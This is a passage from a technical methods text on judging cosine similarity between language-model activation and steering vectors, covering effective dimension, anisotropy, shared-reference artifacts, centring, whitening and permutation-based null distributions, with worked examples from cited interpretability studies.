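With 50 vectors, the estimated effective dimension depends more on the sample size than on the model, and a perfectly isotropic population appears to have 49 dimensions. The resulting null distribution would be too wide. If the true effective dimension were 400, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.05, but an estimate of 44 would give 0.15, and real relationships would look like chance. The 1/sqrt(d) baseline usually makes the null distribution too narrow, so a researcher who corrects for anisotropy with too little data can overshoot.

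Chun and colleagues remove the bias by leaving out the terms in which the same example appears twice. They tested the correction on a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using the last-token activations of sentences in nine languages, with 483 sentences per language. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low at every layer. The corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences. They used single activations, but the arithmetic is the same for differences.

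A more direct method for cosines also avoids building a matrix with 16.8 million entries. It starts with difference vectors that ought to be unrelated, built from data that don't overlap, and takes the reciprocal of the mean squared cosine over all pairs of different vectors. Because no vector is paired with itself, the 1/*P* term doesn't arise. One hundred vectors give 4,950 pairs, though these contain less information than 4,950 independent pairs because they share vectors. In the ten-direction example, this method would give about 44, compared with a participation ratio of 40. The higher number is the right one for judging cosines because it includes the effect of fluctuating lengths.

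In the word-vector experiment above, the reciprocal of the variance was 309.7 in a 300-dimensional space. The trace formula implies that the true value cannot exceed *d* for two vectors from one population with an average cosine of zero, so the excess is presumably sampling error.

### Why the number of components is a poor substitute

Many papers describe dimensionality by the number of principal components (eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in decreasing order of variance) needed to explain 80% or 90% of the variance. This number can be very different from the effective dimension. In the ten-direction example, the first ten components explain 50% of the variance and the others explain about 0.012% each, so reaching 80% takes 2,462 components and reaching 90% takes 3,279. Using 3,279 as *d* in 1/sqrt(*d*) gives a standard deviation of 0.017, but the actual value is 0.151.

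The table compares four ways of distributing the variance at *d* = 4,096. The exact figures assume bell-shaped vectors.

| Where the variance lies | Participation ratio | Approximate sd of the cosine | Exact sd | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 3,687 |
| 10% in one direction, the rest equal | 98 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 3,641 |
| 50% in ten directions, the rest equal | 40 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 3,279 |
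| 50% in one direction, the rest equal | 4 | 0.500 | 0.344 | 3,277 |

The exact standard deviation varies by a factor of 22, but the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance varies by only about 12%. That number depends mainly on the long tail of small eigenvalues, while the standard deviation depends on the few largest. The number of components is always at least 0.81 times the participation ratio, but it can be many times larger, limited only by the dimension of the space.

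Real data show the same gap. For the metaphors in the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components, depending on the topic and the model that produced the vectors, while the first two components explained 25% to 41%. If two eigenvalues hold at least a quarter of the variance, the squares of their shares add up to at least 0.031, so the participation ratio is at most 32 for every topic. Where the first two components explain 41%, it is at most 12.

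Chun and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from neuroscience that if the participation ratio is 40, the 40 largest components typically explain 70–80% of the variance. In the ten-direction example, the 40 largest components explain 50.4%. The rule describes typical neural recordings, and using it in reverse to guess a participation ratio from a variance threshold would be a mistake.

### When one or two directions dominate

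So far the standard deviation has been enough, because ten equally strong directions give a distribution close to a bell curve. When one or two directions dominate, the distribution is no longer close to a bell curve, and the standard deviation is not enough to describe it. The dot product is a sum of one product per axis, and it approaches a bell curve only if no single product dominates the sum. *Axis Tour* (2024), a paper on word vectors, states this requirement as Lindeberg's condition.

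Suppose that one direction holds 10% of the variance and the rest is spread equally, as in the second row of the table. The products from the thousands of small directions nearly cancel, so the cosine is essentially the product of the components of *a* and *b* along the dominant direction. These two components are random, and their product is usually small because one small factor is enough to make it small. Occasionally both are large, which makes the product very large. The distribution therefore has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

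The exact standard deviation in this case is 0.087. If the cosines followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, 0.27% of unrelated pairs would fall beyond three standard deviations, but the actual share is about 1.4%, five times as many. Beyond five standard deviations, at a cosine of 0.44, a normal distribution would have about 6 pairs in 10 million, while the actual figure is about 2 in 10,000. A researcher who measured the standard deviation correctly but assumed a normal distribution would get a p-value several hundred times too small at that cosine.

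When a single direction holds half the variance, the participation ratio overstates the spread of chance cosines. It is 4, which would give a standard deviation of 0.5, but the exact value is 0.344. Smith and colleagues state that their approximation requires each eigenvalue's contribution to be small, and here one eigenvalue is half the total. The tails are no longer long compared with the standard deviation, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and three standard deviations is already 1.03. Large cosines are still common, with about 17% of unrelated pairs above 0.5 or below −0.5. If all directions were equally likely, 0.5 would be 32 standard deviations from zero.

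When one direction dominates the variance, the cutoff has to come from the distribution of chance cosines, not from a multiple of its standard deviation. With 10% of the variance in one direction, only 0.27% of unrelated pairs have an absolute cosine above about 0.34, whereas a cutoff of three standard deviations would be 0.26.

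## Why can unrelated difference vectors have an average cosine that is not zero?

Unrelated difference vectors have a nonzero average cosine when they have a direction in common, which shifts the whole null distribution away from zero. If the vectors are concentrated in a few directions but have no direction in common, chance cosines spread more widely but still average zero. When chance cosines average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a cosine of 0.3 is ordinary, and a cosine of 0.1 means that two vectors are unusually dissimilar.

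The size of the shift has an exact formula. For independent vectors *u* and *v* of length 1,

$$E[\cos] = E[u] \cdot E[v]$$

If two independent difference vectors come from the same population, their average cosine is the squared length of that population's average unit vector. This is zero when the directions in the population cancel out and positive otherwise. A squared length can't be negative, so a negative average cosine means the vectors come from different populations or depend on each other.

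A nonzero average cosine also makes 1/E[cos²] unreliable as an estimate of the effective dimension. If the cosines have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean squared cosine is 0.0904, which gives an effective dimension of about 11. Using the variance, 0.0004, instead gives 2,500.

### Raw activations share a large mean

The shift is easiest to see in the activations themselves, before any subtraction. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports it for UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. At the middle layers, the average cosine is 0.75 between two random text-token activations, 0.74 between two image-token activations, and 0.65 between a text-token activation and an image-token activation. By the formula, at least three quarters of a text activation's squared length lies, on average, along one fixed direction.

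Sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence by one vector, can be even more alike. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 models, including these five:

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
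| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

GPT-2's average cosine of 0.996 requires a large shared mean, in addition to the dominant coordinate that Parupudi cites as the cause. Variance is scatter around the mean, so variance concentrated in one coordinate would, by itself, make some cosines strongly positive and others strongly negative, with an average of zero. E5-large has a large shared mean but almost no concentration in any single coordinate, so researchers have to measure the two properties separately.

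Researchers have known about the shared mean for years under the name anisotropy, a word that elsewhere refers to unequal variance. Kawin Ethayarajh defined anisotropy in 2019 as the average cosine between random tokens, and found it high in the language models of the time. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) found averages above 0.5 in RoBERTa and attributed them to a few outlier neurons, coordinates whose values are much higher or lower than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine into *d* terms, one per coordinate, and found that a handful of "rogue" dimensions dominated the sum.

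### What subtraction removes

Subtracting one activation from another exactly removes any mean they share. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. Yet the happy-minus-sad vectors from images and from sentences have a cosine of 0.47, because each subtraction removes whatever is common to its own kind of input. For size, depth and left-right position, the cosines between the image and text vectors are between −0.02 and 0.03, so no large offset common to both kinds of vector seems to remain.

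A mean over a finite number of inputs differs from the mean over unlimited inputs, and subtracting one such mean from another also combines their errors. If two difference vectors use the same reference group, they share the error in that group's mean.

### Two differences with one reference

Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* are means over three groups of inputs that don't really differ. After the common mean cancels, only sampling errors remain. They are independent, average zero, and each has an expected squared length of σ². A researcher who uses *c* as the reference for both of the others gets *a* − *c* and *b* − *c*, and their dot product is

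$$(a-c)\cdot(b-c) = a\cdot b - a\cdot c - b\cdot c + c\cdot c$$

The first three terms of the dot product average zero, and the last averages σ². Each difference has an expected squared length of 2σ², with σ² from each of its two means. The cosine is therefore about σ²/(2σ²), or 0.5, even though all three groups came from the same population.

If the groups have different sizes, their errors have different lengths. With *n* examples in a group, the squared error is proportional to 1/*n*, so

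$$\cos \approx \frac{1/n_c}{\sqrt{(1/n_a + 1/n_c)(1/n_b + 1/n_c)}}$$

When *a* and *b* have the same number of examples and the reference has *k* times as many, this simplifies to 1/(*k* + 1).

| Size of reference group relative to the others | Expected cosine from noise alone | In units of 1/sqrt(d) at *d* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 6 |
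| 100 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The same problem arises in clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) gives the correlation between two such comparisons as *A*/(*A* + 1), where *A* is the number of patients on each treatment divided by the number of controls. This is the same formula with *A* = 1/*k*. In its example, the prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE, two patients were assigned to the control group for every one on each treatment, so the correlation would be 1/3. If the comparisons share only some of their controls, the correlation shrinks in proportion, so sharing half of an equal-sized control group gives 0.25. *Platform Trials* (2023) derives a version for groups of any size. The correlation can't be observed in a single trial, which gives only one result per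 comparison, but it can be observed in a single pair of difference vectors because they have thousands of coordinates.

The table applies when there is no real difference. When there are real differences, the shared error makes up a smaller part of each difference vector. More examples then lower the expected cosine, although they don't narrow the spread of chance cosines. Suppose that single activations scatter ten times as far from their group's mean as the real differences are long, and that the real differences for *a* and *b* are at right angles. The expected cosine is 0.49 with 5 examples in every group, 0.40 with 50, 0.14 with 500 and 0.02 with 5,000.

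The scatter is usually unknown, but one can estimate its effect by rebuilding one difference vector from entirely new examples and measuring its cosine, *r*, with the original. When all groups are equally large, the shared reference adds about (1 − *r*)/2 to the cosine between two unrelated differences. For the steering vectors that Braun and colleagues built from hundreds of examples, *r* was above 0.99, so the effect would be at most about 0.005. At *r* = 0.8 it would be about 0.1.

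Using one half of the reference group for *a* and the other half for *b* removes the problem, because the two errors are then independent. Each difference gets a little noisier, but this is usually acceptable.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* computes each concept vector by subtracting the mean activation over 100 nouns from the activation for one prompt. If concept words vary about as much as the nouns do, this shared reference adds only about 0.01 to the vectors' average cosine, which is 0.032.

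The sign flips when one difference subtracts the shared mean and the other adds it. The dot product of *a* − *b* and *b* − *c* contains −*b*·*b*, so with pure noise the cosine is about −0.5. This can hide a real relationship. Suppose someone has groups of negative, neutral and positive reviews and wants to know whether going from negative to neutral is the same direction as going from neutral to positive. If the two steps really are identical, with squared length *s*², the expected cosine is

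$$\frac{s^2 - \sigma^2}{s^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

When the squared error of each mean is as large as *s*², the cosine is zero, and two identical steps look unrelated.

Patrawala and colleagues found cosines of about −0.2 between adjacent layers' contributions. These differences also share a vector, because the state between two layers ends one difference and starts the next, but sharing it doesn't cause the artifact here. The artifact requires an error in the middle vector that the outer two don't contain. The state between layers has no such error, because the next layer adds its output to that exact state, so each difference is one layer's output.

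### Offsets that every pair has in common

Difference vectors for unrelated concepts share an offset if the positive prompts all differ from their partners in the same way, such as by including an extra instruction, being longer, or ending in "Yes" instead of "No". The average cosine between these vectors is then roughly the fraction of their squared length that comes from the offset. For example, an offset about a third as long as the vectors accounts for about 10% of their squared length and gives an average cosine of about 0.1.

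Researchers can cancel some of these offsets when they design the prompts. If "Yes" is the positive answer in half of the pairs and "No" in the other half, the difference between the two words averages out. With a 60/40 split, the average retains a fifth of the difference's length.

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations by a similar vector on every prompt, so no choice of prompts will cancel the shift. When this happens, the difference that fine-tuning makes to the activations on a poem will have a high cosine with the difference it makes on a tax form. The high cosine would reflect this shared shift rather than any connection between poems and tax forms.

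Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built vectors for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each vector was the mean activation over 800 recordings of ten speakers minus the mean over neutral recordings. At layer 24, the angry and happy vectors had a cosine of 0.69. For comparison, Kuli also built vectors separately from each half of the speakers. The happy vectors from the two halves had a cosine of 0.60, and happy had a cosine of 0.59 with surprise. So a happy vector was about as similar to a surprise vector as to a happy vector from different speakers.

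Kuli estimates that about a third of the similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers. The two halves presumably also had separate neutral recordings, so that third would include any effect of the shared neutral mean. Most of the similarity remained after the split, which suggests that angry, happy and surprised speech differ from neutral speech in a similar way.

Biologists see the same problem in gene-expression data, where they measure the effect of altering a gene as the mean over altered cells minus the mean over control cells. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that a biased control mean makes all these effects look alike, because the gap between altered and control cells outweighs the differences among alterations. It suggests using the mean of all altered cells as the reference instead. Interpretability researchers often do the equivalent by subtracting the mean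 of a set of vectors from each one, though this also affects the cosines.

### Centring forces the average below zero

After someone subtracts the mean of *K* vectors from each of them, the results *d*₁, …, *d*_K add up to zero, and so does the squared length of their sum:

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} d_i \cdot d_j$$

If all *K* vectors have length *L*, the first sum is *KL*². The second has *K*(*K* − 1) terms that average *L*² times the average cosine. Solving for the average cosine gives

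$$\overline{\cos} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

This holds for any vectors of equal length, whatever they represent. If the lengths differ, the dot products still add up to a negative number, and longer vectors have more weight in that sum.

Subtracting the midpoint of two vectors from both gives vectors whose cosine is always −1. This explains a result in UniAR, which scaled activations to unit length and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. The average cosine fell from 0.75 to 0.17 for text pairs, from 0.74 to 0.16 for image pairs, and from 0.65 to −0.17 for pairs of one text and one image activation. After centring, the two group means point in opposite directions, so they produce average cosines of the same size, positive within each group and negative across groups.

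With six vectors, the average cosine is −0.2. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) centres vectors for six basic emotions in this way. It then removes the directions that together explain at least half of the variance among neutral inputs, which leaves the sum of the six vectors at zero. A cosine of zero between anger and disgust would therefore be above average for such a set.

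Centring affects comparisons between two sets differently, because the average cosine of mismatched pairs then depends on that of matched pairs. Xing and colleagues found cosines of 0.15 to 0.31 between text-derived and image-derived vectors for the same emotion. With six emotions, if each set sums to zero and all vectors have equal length, a matched average of 0.25 means the mismatched average must be −0.05. Part of the gap between matched and mismatched pairs is therefore a result of centring.

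Subtracting a set's mean from each of its vectors makes their average cosine slightly negative, but the effect is negligible in large sets. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) subtracts the mean over 171 emotions, which gives an average of about −0.006. At *d* = 4,096, the forced average is smaller in magnitude than 1/sqrt(d) once the set has more than about 65 vectors.

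Removing a shared direction estimated from only a few vectors has much the same effect. Kuli computed the direction that best fits all four emotion vectors and projected it out, which changed the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to −0.56. After this step, the four remaining vectors must add up to zero when each is weighted by its original projection onto the removed direction. If sadness had only a small projection, the other three weighted vectors nearly cancel, and three vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of −0.5. The −0.56 is therefore poor evidence that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites.

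### Do difference vectors inherit the dominant directions?

The sampling error in a difference between two independent means has the same covariance as the activations, up to scale, so it varies most in the same directions. Matched pairs reduce this effect because their two prompts share a topic and most of their wording, so subtraction removes some of the variance due to topic and wording. The real difference between two conditions can point in any direction, and only measurement can show which.

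In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for 27 concepts, such as male versus female or country versus capital, from word pairs at the final layer of 17 models. They compared these with the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. For each vector, they took the matrix's eigenvectors in order of decreasing variance until these covered half of the vector's squared length. On average, these eigenvectors held 93% of the matrix's variance, compared with 76% for random directions. So the concept vectors lay mostly in the low-variance tail.

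The pattern was clear in 14 of the 17 models. The two Llama 3.2 models showed almost no gap, and in OLMoE the concept vectors reached half their length earlier than random directions did.

Subtraction itself could cause this concentration in the tail, because it cancels the large components that paired words share along the high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two methods that don't subtract. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions that can reconstruct activations from a few entries at a time, and linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept. Both methods gave negative scores, where a negative score means that a direction is concentrated in the tail.

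Random directions also score below zero, because they spread their length evenly while the variance is uneven. Across the nine Qwen models, they scored between −0.16 and −0.21. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185 and random directions −0.175, so the probe result for that model adds almost no evidence. The sparse autoencoder scores for Gemma 2 are more convincing, at −0.24 for the 2B model and −0.28 for the 9B model.

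The main limitation is that the spectrum comes from the unembedding matrix. A direction with little variance in that matrix may have a lot in the activations, and the spread of chance cosines depends on which directions the difference vectors concentrate in. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the covariance of the activations might give a different result. Their finding makes it less likely that concept vectors just copy the directions that matter most for predicting tokens, but it doesn't give the effective dimension of the concept vectors.

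### What the repairs change

A researcher can keep the vectors unchanged and estimate the centre of the null distribution by resampling, or transform the vectors so that the null distribution is centred on zero again. Every such transformation changes what the cosine measures.

Centring on a broad reference set is the mildest correction. It removes a common offset, such as a shared fine-tuning shift, so the cosine measures whether two vectors resemble each other more than typical vectors in that set do. Centring takes relatively little data. If the *M* reference vectors come from the same population as the vectors under test but don't include them, sampling error leaves an average cosine of about +1/(*M* + 1), or 0.01 for 100 vectors. One centre is not enough for data in several clusters, as UniAR's remaining cosine of 0.17 shows.

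Dropping outlier coordinates, or projecting out the few directions with the most variance, mainly narrows the spread of the cosines. It can also lower the average cosine between raw activations when their shared mean lies in those coordinates, but a constant value in an outlier coordinate has already cancelled in a difference vector. Finding the outliers takes little data, since 200 vectors are enough to estimate one coordinate's variance to within about 10%.

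Removing the dominant directions may also discard useful information. When Parupudi removed the top ten principal directions from sentence embeddings, the rank correlation between cosines and sentence-similarity labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42 in the nine models with the most concentrated variance. Removing ten random directions made little difference, so the gain was specific to the dominant ones. In the ten models with well-spread variance, the correlation fell by 0.014. Kuli found a larger loss when steering Moshi. The full angry vector reached 26% of the anger score that real angry recordings receive. Keeping half of the shared component raised this to 40%, but removing all of it lowered it to 2%.

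Whitening is the most thorough correction, and with exactly the right covariance it returns the spread of the cosines to 1/sqrt(d). It doesn't move their centre, so any shared offset has to be subtracted first. Whitening also magnifies directions that hardly vary, so two steering vectors can have a high whitened cosine and still push the model in quite different directions.

Whitening also needs far more data, because it uses the full covariance matrix. If someone centres *n* linearly independent vectors (*n* ≤ *d*) and whitens them with their own covariance, ignoring the directions in which they don't vary, every pair has a cosine of exactly −1/(*n* − 1), whatever the vectors originally contained. With 240 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, all 28,680 pairs would have a cosine of −0.004. Kuli had that much data for a classifier and first reduced it to 30 principal components.

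When there are more vectors than dimensions, whitening works approximately. If the covariance is estimated from *n* Gaussian vectors, new vectors whitened with it have an effective dimension of about *d*(1 − *d*/*n*). At *d* = 4,096, that is only about 2,050 for *n* = 8,192 and 3,700 for *n* = 41,000.

Even with a good estimate, the whitened space may have no special meaning. Acharya and colleagues originally set out to test a proposal by Park and colleagues (2024) that the covariance of the unembedding matrix defines the right geometry for concepts, where concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. If so, whitening with that covariance should make it easier to map a concept vector from one language to another. They compared mapping with and without whitening for four language pairs in each of the 17 models.

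Acharya and colleagues also ran a matched-spectrum control, which kept the eigenvalues of the covariance but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. Whitening beat the unwhitened mapping in 50.3% of comparisons with the real covariance and 51.0% with the control, and the average gain in cosine was about 0.001 in both cases. They conclude that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions, though a gain this small leaves little benefit to explain. They used the unembedding covariance, so whitening with the covariance of the activations could still give a different result.

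## How is an empirical null distribution estimated by resampling?

Researchers estimate an empirical null distribution by altering the data to remove the relation under test, recomputing the cosine, and repeating this thousands of times. The right alteration depends on the null hypothesis. For example, if the steering vectors for honesty and politeness have a cosine of 0.3, one null hypothesis is that both vectors contain only sampling noise. Another is that both vectors capture their concepts, but honesty and politeness are no more alike than two randomly chosen concepts. A cosine of 0.3 may be far outside the null distribution for sampling noise but in the middle of the one for randomly chosen concepts.

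| Procedure | What it preserves | What it destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle condition labels and rebuild both vectors | The activations and the set sizes | The link between activations and conditions | Would meaningless labels give vectors this similar? |
| Flip the signs of paired differences | The pairs, and each difference up to its sign | Any direction the pairs have in common | Would pairs without a consistent difference give this cosine? |
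| Pair vectors from mismatched tokens or prompts | Both sets of vectors, with their offsets | Which vector belongs with which | Are vectors from the same input more alike than vectors from different inputs? |
| Compare unrelated concepts, using the same pipeline | Everything the pipeline adds to every vector | The relation between the two chosen concepts | Are these concepts more alike than concepts in general? |
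| Draw vectors from the measured covariance | The variance along every direction | The mean, and anything the covariance leaves out | Would random vectors with this spread be as similar? |
| Permute coordinates | The entries of each vector | The directions the vectors share | Would vectors with no common geometry be as similar? |
| Fit the null to the bulk of observed scores | Whatever typical pairs have in common | Nothing, since it involves no resampling | Is this pair exceptional among pairs of its kind? |

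### Shuffling the condition labels

Let *X*⁺ and *X*⁻ be the positive and negative activations for one concept, and *Y*⁺ and *Y*⁻ those for another. The null hypothesis is that the labels carry no information, so positive and negative activations come from the same distribution.

1. Compute *u* = mean(*X*⁺) − mean(*X*⁻), *v* = mean(*Y*⁺) − mean(*Y*⁻) and *c* = cos(*u*, *v*). Set *count* to 0.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 *B* times.
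3. Pool *X*⁺ and *X*⁻, shuffle the pool, deal it into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the difference in means *u*\*.
4. Do the same with *Y*⁺ and *Y*⁻ to get *v*\*.
5. Compute *c*\* = cos(*u*\*, *v*\*).
6. If |*c*\*| ≥ |*c*|, add 1 to *count*.
7. Report *p* = (1 + *count*)/(*B* + 1).

Resampling doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix or an effective dimension. Each shuffled vector is a difference between means of real activations, with the same group sizes as the real vector, so concentration in a few directions and unusually long examples affect the shuffled and real vectors alike.

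The shuffle has to preserve any overlap between the two datasets. If both concepts use the same reference group, the researcher should pool all three groups and randomly divide the pool into three new ones. Every shuffled pair of vectors then also shares a reference, and with groups of equal size the null distribution centres on about 0.5. Shuffling *X* and *Y* separately would centre it on zero, and the effect of the shared reference would look like a real similarity between the concepts.

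A small p-value from this procedure can come from a confound rather than a relationship between the concepts. If the positive prompts for both honesty and politeness contain the same extra instruction, the real vectors share an offset, and shuffling removes that offset along with the concepts. The test then correctly rejects the hypothesis that both vectors are noise, but honesty and politeness may still be unrelated.

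### What the p-value can resolve

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses the same formula for the p-value. If the labels are arbitrary, the real labelling is one of *B* + 1 equally likely ones, so the chance that its cosine ranks among the *k* most extreme is *k*/(*B* + 1). Adding 1 to the count and to *B* includes the real labelling in the comparison.

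With *B* shuffles, the smallest attainable p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles and about 0.00005 for 20,000. Testing many pairs can require more shuffles because the Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For example, 1,000 tests at an overall level of 0.05 need p-values of 0.00005 or less, which takes at least 19,999 shuffles. More shuffles also make the estimated p-value more precise. Near *p* = 0.05, its standard error is about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and 0.0015 with 20,000.

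Extra shuffles don't help when the data allow few distinct arrangements. There are only 70 ways to assign eight activations to two groups of four, and swapping the groups only reverses the vector. If the researcher holds the other vector fixed, a two-sided p-value cannot go below 2/70, or about 0.029.

The pseudocode above is two-sided, because it counts large negative cosines as well as large positive ones. A one-sided test counts only *c*\* ≥ *c*, and is appropriate if the researcher decided beforehand that only a positive cosine would support the hypothesis. Comparing absolute values makes sense only if the null distribution centres on zero. If chance cosines cluster around 0.3, a real cosine of 0.1 is unusually low, but nearly every shuffled value has a larger absolute value, so the formula gives a *p* close to 1. Doubling the smaller of the two one-sided p-values avoids this problem.

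### Four nulls for one axis

*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of procedure matters. The researchers prompted language models to answer questions as 75 different characters, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. They sorted these roles into five levels of 15, running from individuals to nations and global bodies, and averaged the activations over 1,200 answers per role. Their "granularity axis" is a difference in means, the average of the 30 roles in the top two levels minus the average of the 30 in the bottom two. It leaves out the 15 roles in the middle level.

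They then computed the first principal component of the 75 role vectors, which is the direction along which the roles vary most. Its cosine with the axis was 0.972 in Qwen3-8B and 0.960 in Llama-3.1-8B. At Llama's width of 4,096, the 1/sqrt(d) baseline puts 0.960 at 61 standard deviations from zero. But that baseline assumes independent vectors, and the component and the axis both come from the same 75 role vectors. Those vectors also vary mostly along a few directions, with a participation ratio of 5.0 in Llama and 3.4 in Qwen.

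Qin and colleagues built four null distributions from 20,000 random draws each. The table gives the p-values under each for three statistics, with Qwen first and Llama second. "Order of the roles" is the rank correlation between a role's level and its position along the axis.

| What they randomized | Cosine with first component | Order of the roles | Gap between levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
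| All 75 labels, rebuilding the axis | 0.0011 / 0.0007 | 0.131 / 0.071 | 0.320 / 0.318 |
| Labels of the 60 roles at the ends, rebuilding the axis | 0.0026 / 0.0016 | 0.154 / 0.090 | 0.307 / 0.311 |
| A random axis, 30 roles against 30 | 0.0014 / 0.0011 | 0.132 / 0.072 | 0.318 / 0.318 |
| Labels only, keeping the real axis | not applicable | 0.00005 / 0.00005 | 0.418 / 0.415 |

The cosine passes every test that applies to it, but by a smaller margin than 61 standard deviations would suggest. In Llama, about one relabelling in 1,400 produced an axis at least as close to the first component as the real one.

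Whether the rank correlation between the roles is significant depends on the null. With the real axis held fixed, none of the 20,000 shuffles matched the observed correlation of about 0.95, so the p-value is the smallest the test can give. When the axis was rebuilt for each draw, 13% of the draws for Qwen had a correlation at least as high as the observed one. This is probably because the first component explains 53% of the variance among Qwen's role vectors, so an axis built from an arbitrary split of the roles will often lie largely along that component and rank the roles in much the same order.

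The rebuilt version is the right one here because Qin and colleagues used the level labels to construct the axis, and a fair null has to repeat that step. A fixed axis would be right if it came from other data. In a separate experiment on eight subject areas, they did something close to this by building the axis from seven areas and testing it on the eighth. The average rank correlation between the five levels and their positions was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the model and token position.

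The gap between levels 4 and 5 was not significant in any version of the test, so the data do not establish that the axis separates institutions from nations. No version can test the finding that one component accounts for 53% of the variance, because shuffling the labels does not change that component.

### When shuffling is invalid

Permutation tests assume exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, relabelling the data does not change its joint distribution. Prompts that come in groups often violate this assumption.

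Suppose that a researcher writes 20 templates, uses ten for the positive prompts and ten for the negative ones, and fills each with ten topics. Each side then has 100 prompts but only ten independent templates. Suppose also that half of the variance comes from the templates and lies in ten directions, while the other half comes from the topics and is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Averaging divides the topic variance by 100 but the template variance by only ten. As a result, about 91% of the variance of the error in the real difference in means lies in the ten template directions. The error's participation ratio is 12, so chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.29.

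Shuffling the 200 prompts individually puts prompts from the same template on both sides, which divides both kinds of variance by 100. Only half of the variance then lies in the ten directions, so the estimated standard deviation is about 0.16. A cosine of 0.4 would appear to be 2.5 standard deviations from zero when it is really 1.4.

The remedy is to shuffle labels by template, so that all ten prompts from a template keep the same label. Twenty templates allow 184,756 ways to choose which ten are positive, which is plenty. Three positive and three negative templates allow only 20, and adding prompts per template doesn't increase that number. If every template has both a positive and a negative version, the researcher should instead swap labels within each template. Tokens from one document also resemble each other, so they should be shuffled as a block.

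Qin and colleagues follow this principle in their experiment on eight subject areas. They had 3,840 observations per model and token position, 20 for each of 192 combinations of subject area and question. To compute confidence intervals, they used a bootstrap that resampled whole combinations with replacement, keeping each one's observations together. A bootstrap measures the uncertainty of an estimate and doesn't produce a null distribution, but a permutation test must also treat each combination as a block.

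Groups with different covariances cause a subtler problem, because shuffling tests whether two distributions are identical, not just whether their means are equal. Suppose the activations of 20 positive and 200 negative prompts scatter equally far but in different directions. About 91% of the error in the real difference comes from the small group. But the large group makes up 91% of the shuffled pool, so the null distribution mostly reflects the directions in which that group scatters. Using groups of equal size largely avoids this.

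### Flipping signs and mismatching inputs

When prompts come in matched pairs, the natural way to relabel them is to swap the two members of a pair, which flips the sign of their difference. Multiplying each pair's difference by +1 or −1 at random, averaging the results, and taking the cosine gives one draw from the null distribution. This keeps the pairing, so variance that the two prompts share still cancels. But if the pairs have a real difference in common, the sign-flipped means can retain part of it, as the next section shows.

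With *n* pairs there are 2ⁿ sign patterns, so ten pairs give 1,024 and twenty give about a million. The number of patterns limits how small the p-value can be. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, seem to have reached this limit, although they flipped the signs of accuracy gains, not activation differences. They fine-tuned several models to have more regular internal geometry and compared each model's accuracy before and after. Three of their four comparisons have the same p-value, 0.0013 before correction for four tests and 0.0052 after. They evaluated eleven open models. If all eleven were included and all improved, only two of the 2,048 sign patterns would be as extreme as the real one, and the two-sided p-value would be about 0.001 however large the improvement.

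Mismatching tests whether two vectors from the same input are more alike than vectors from different inputs. The researcher keeps one set of vectors in order, shuffles the other, and recomputes the cosines. Both sets keep their means and covariances, so a shared offset raises the matched and mismatched cosines equally and doesn't count as evidence. Patrawala and colleagues used a null of this kind to measure layer contributions. Gröger and colleagues do the same with whole sets of activations from two networks, shuffling which inputs correspond.

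Mismatching vectors removes more of what they share when their inputs are further apart. Two tokens from the same article still share a topic, while two tokens from different articles may share little more than a language. A random shuffle also leaves one vector with its original partner on average, however many vectors there are. These matches belong in the count for a p-value because the real pairing is one of the possible shuffles. An estimate of only the spread of unrelated cosines should exclude them.

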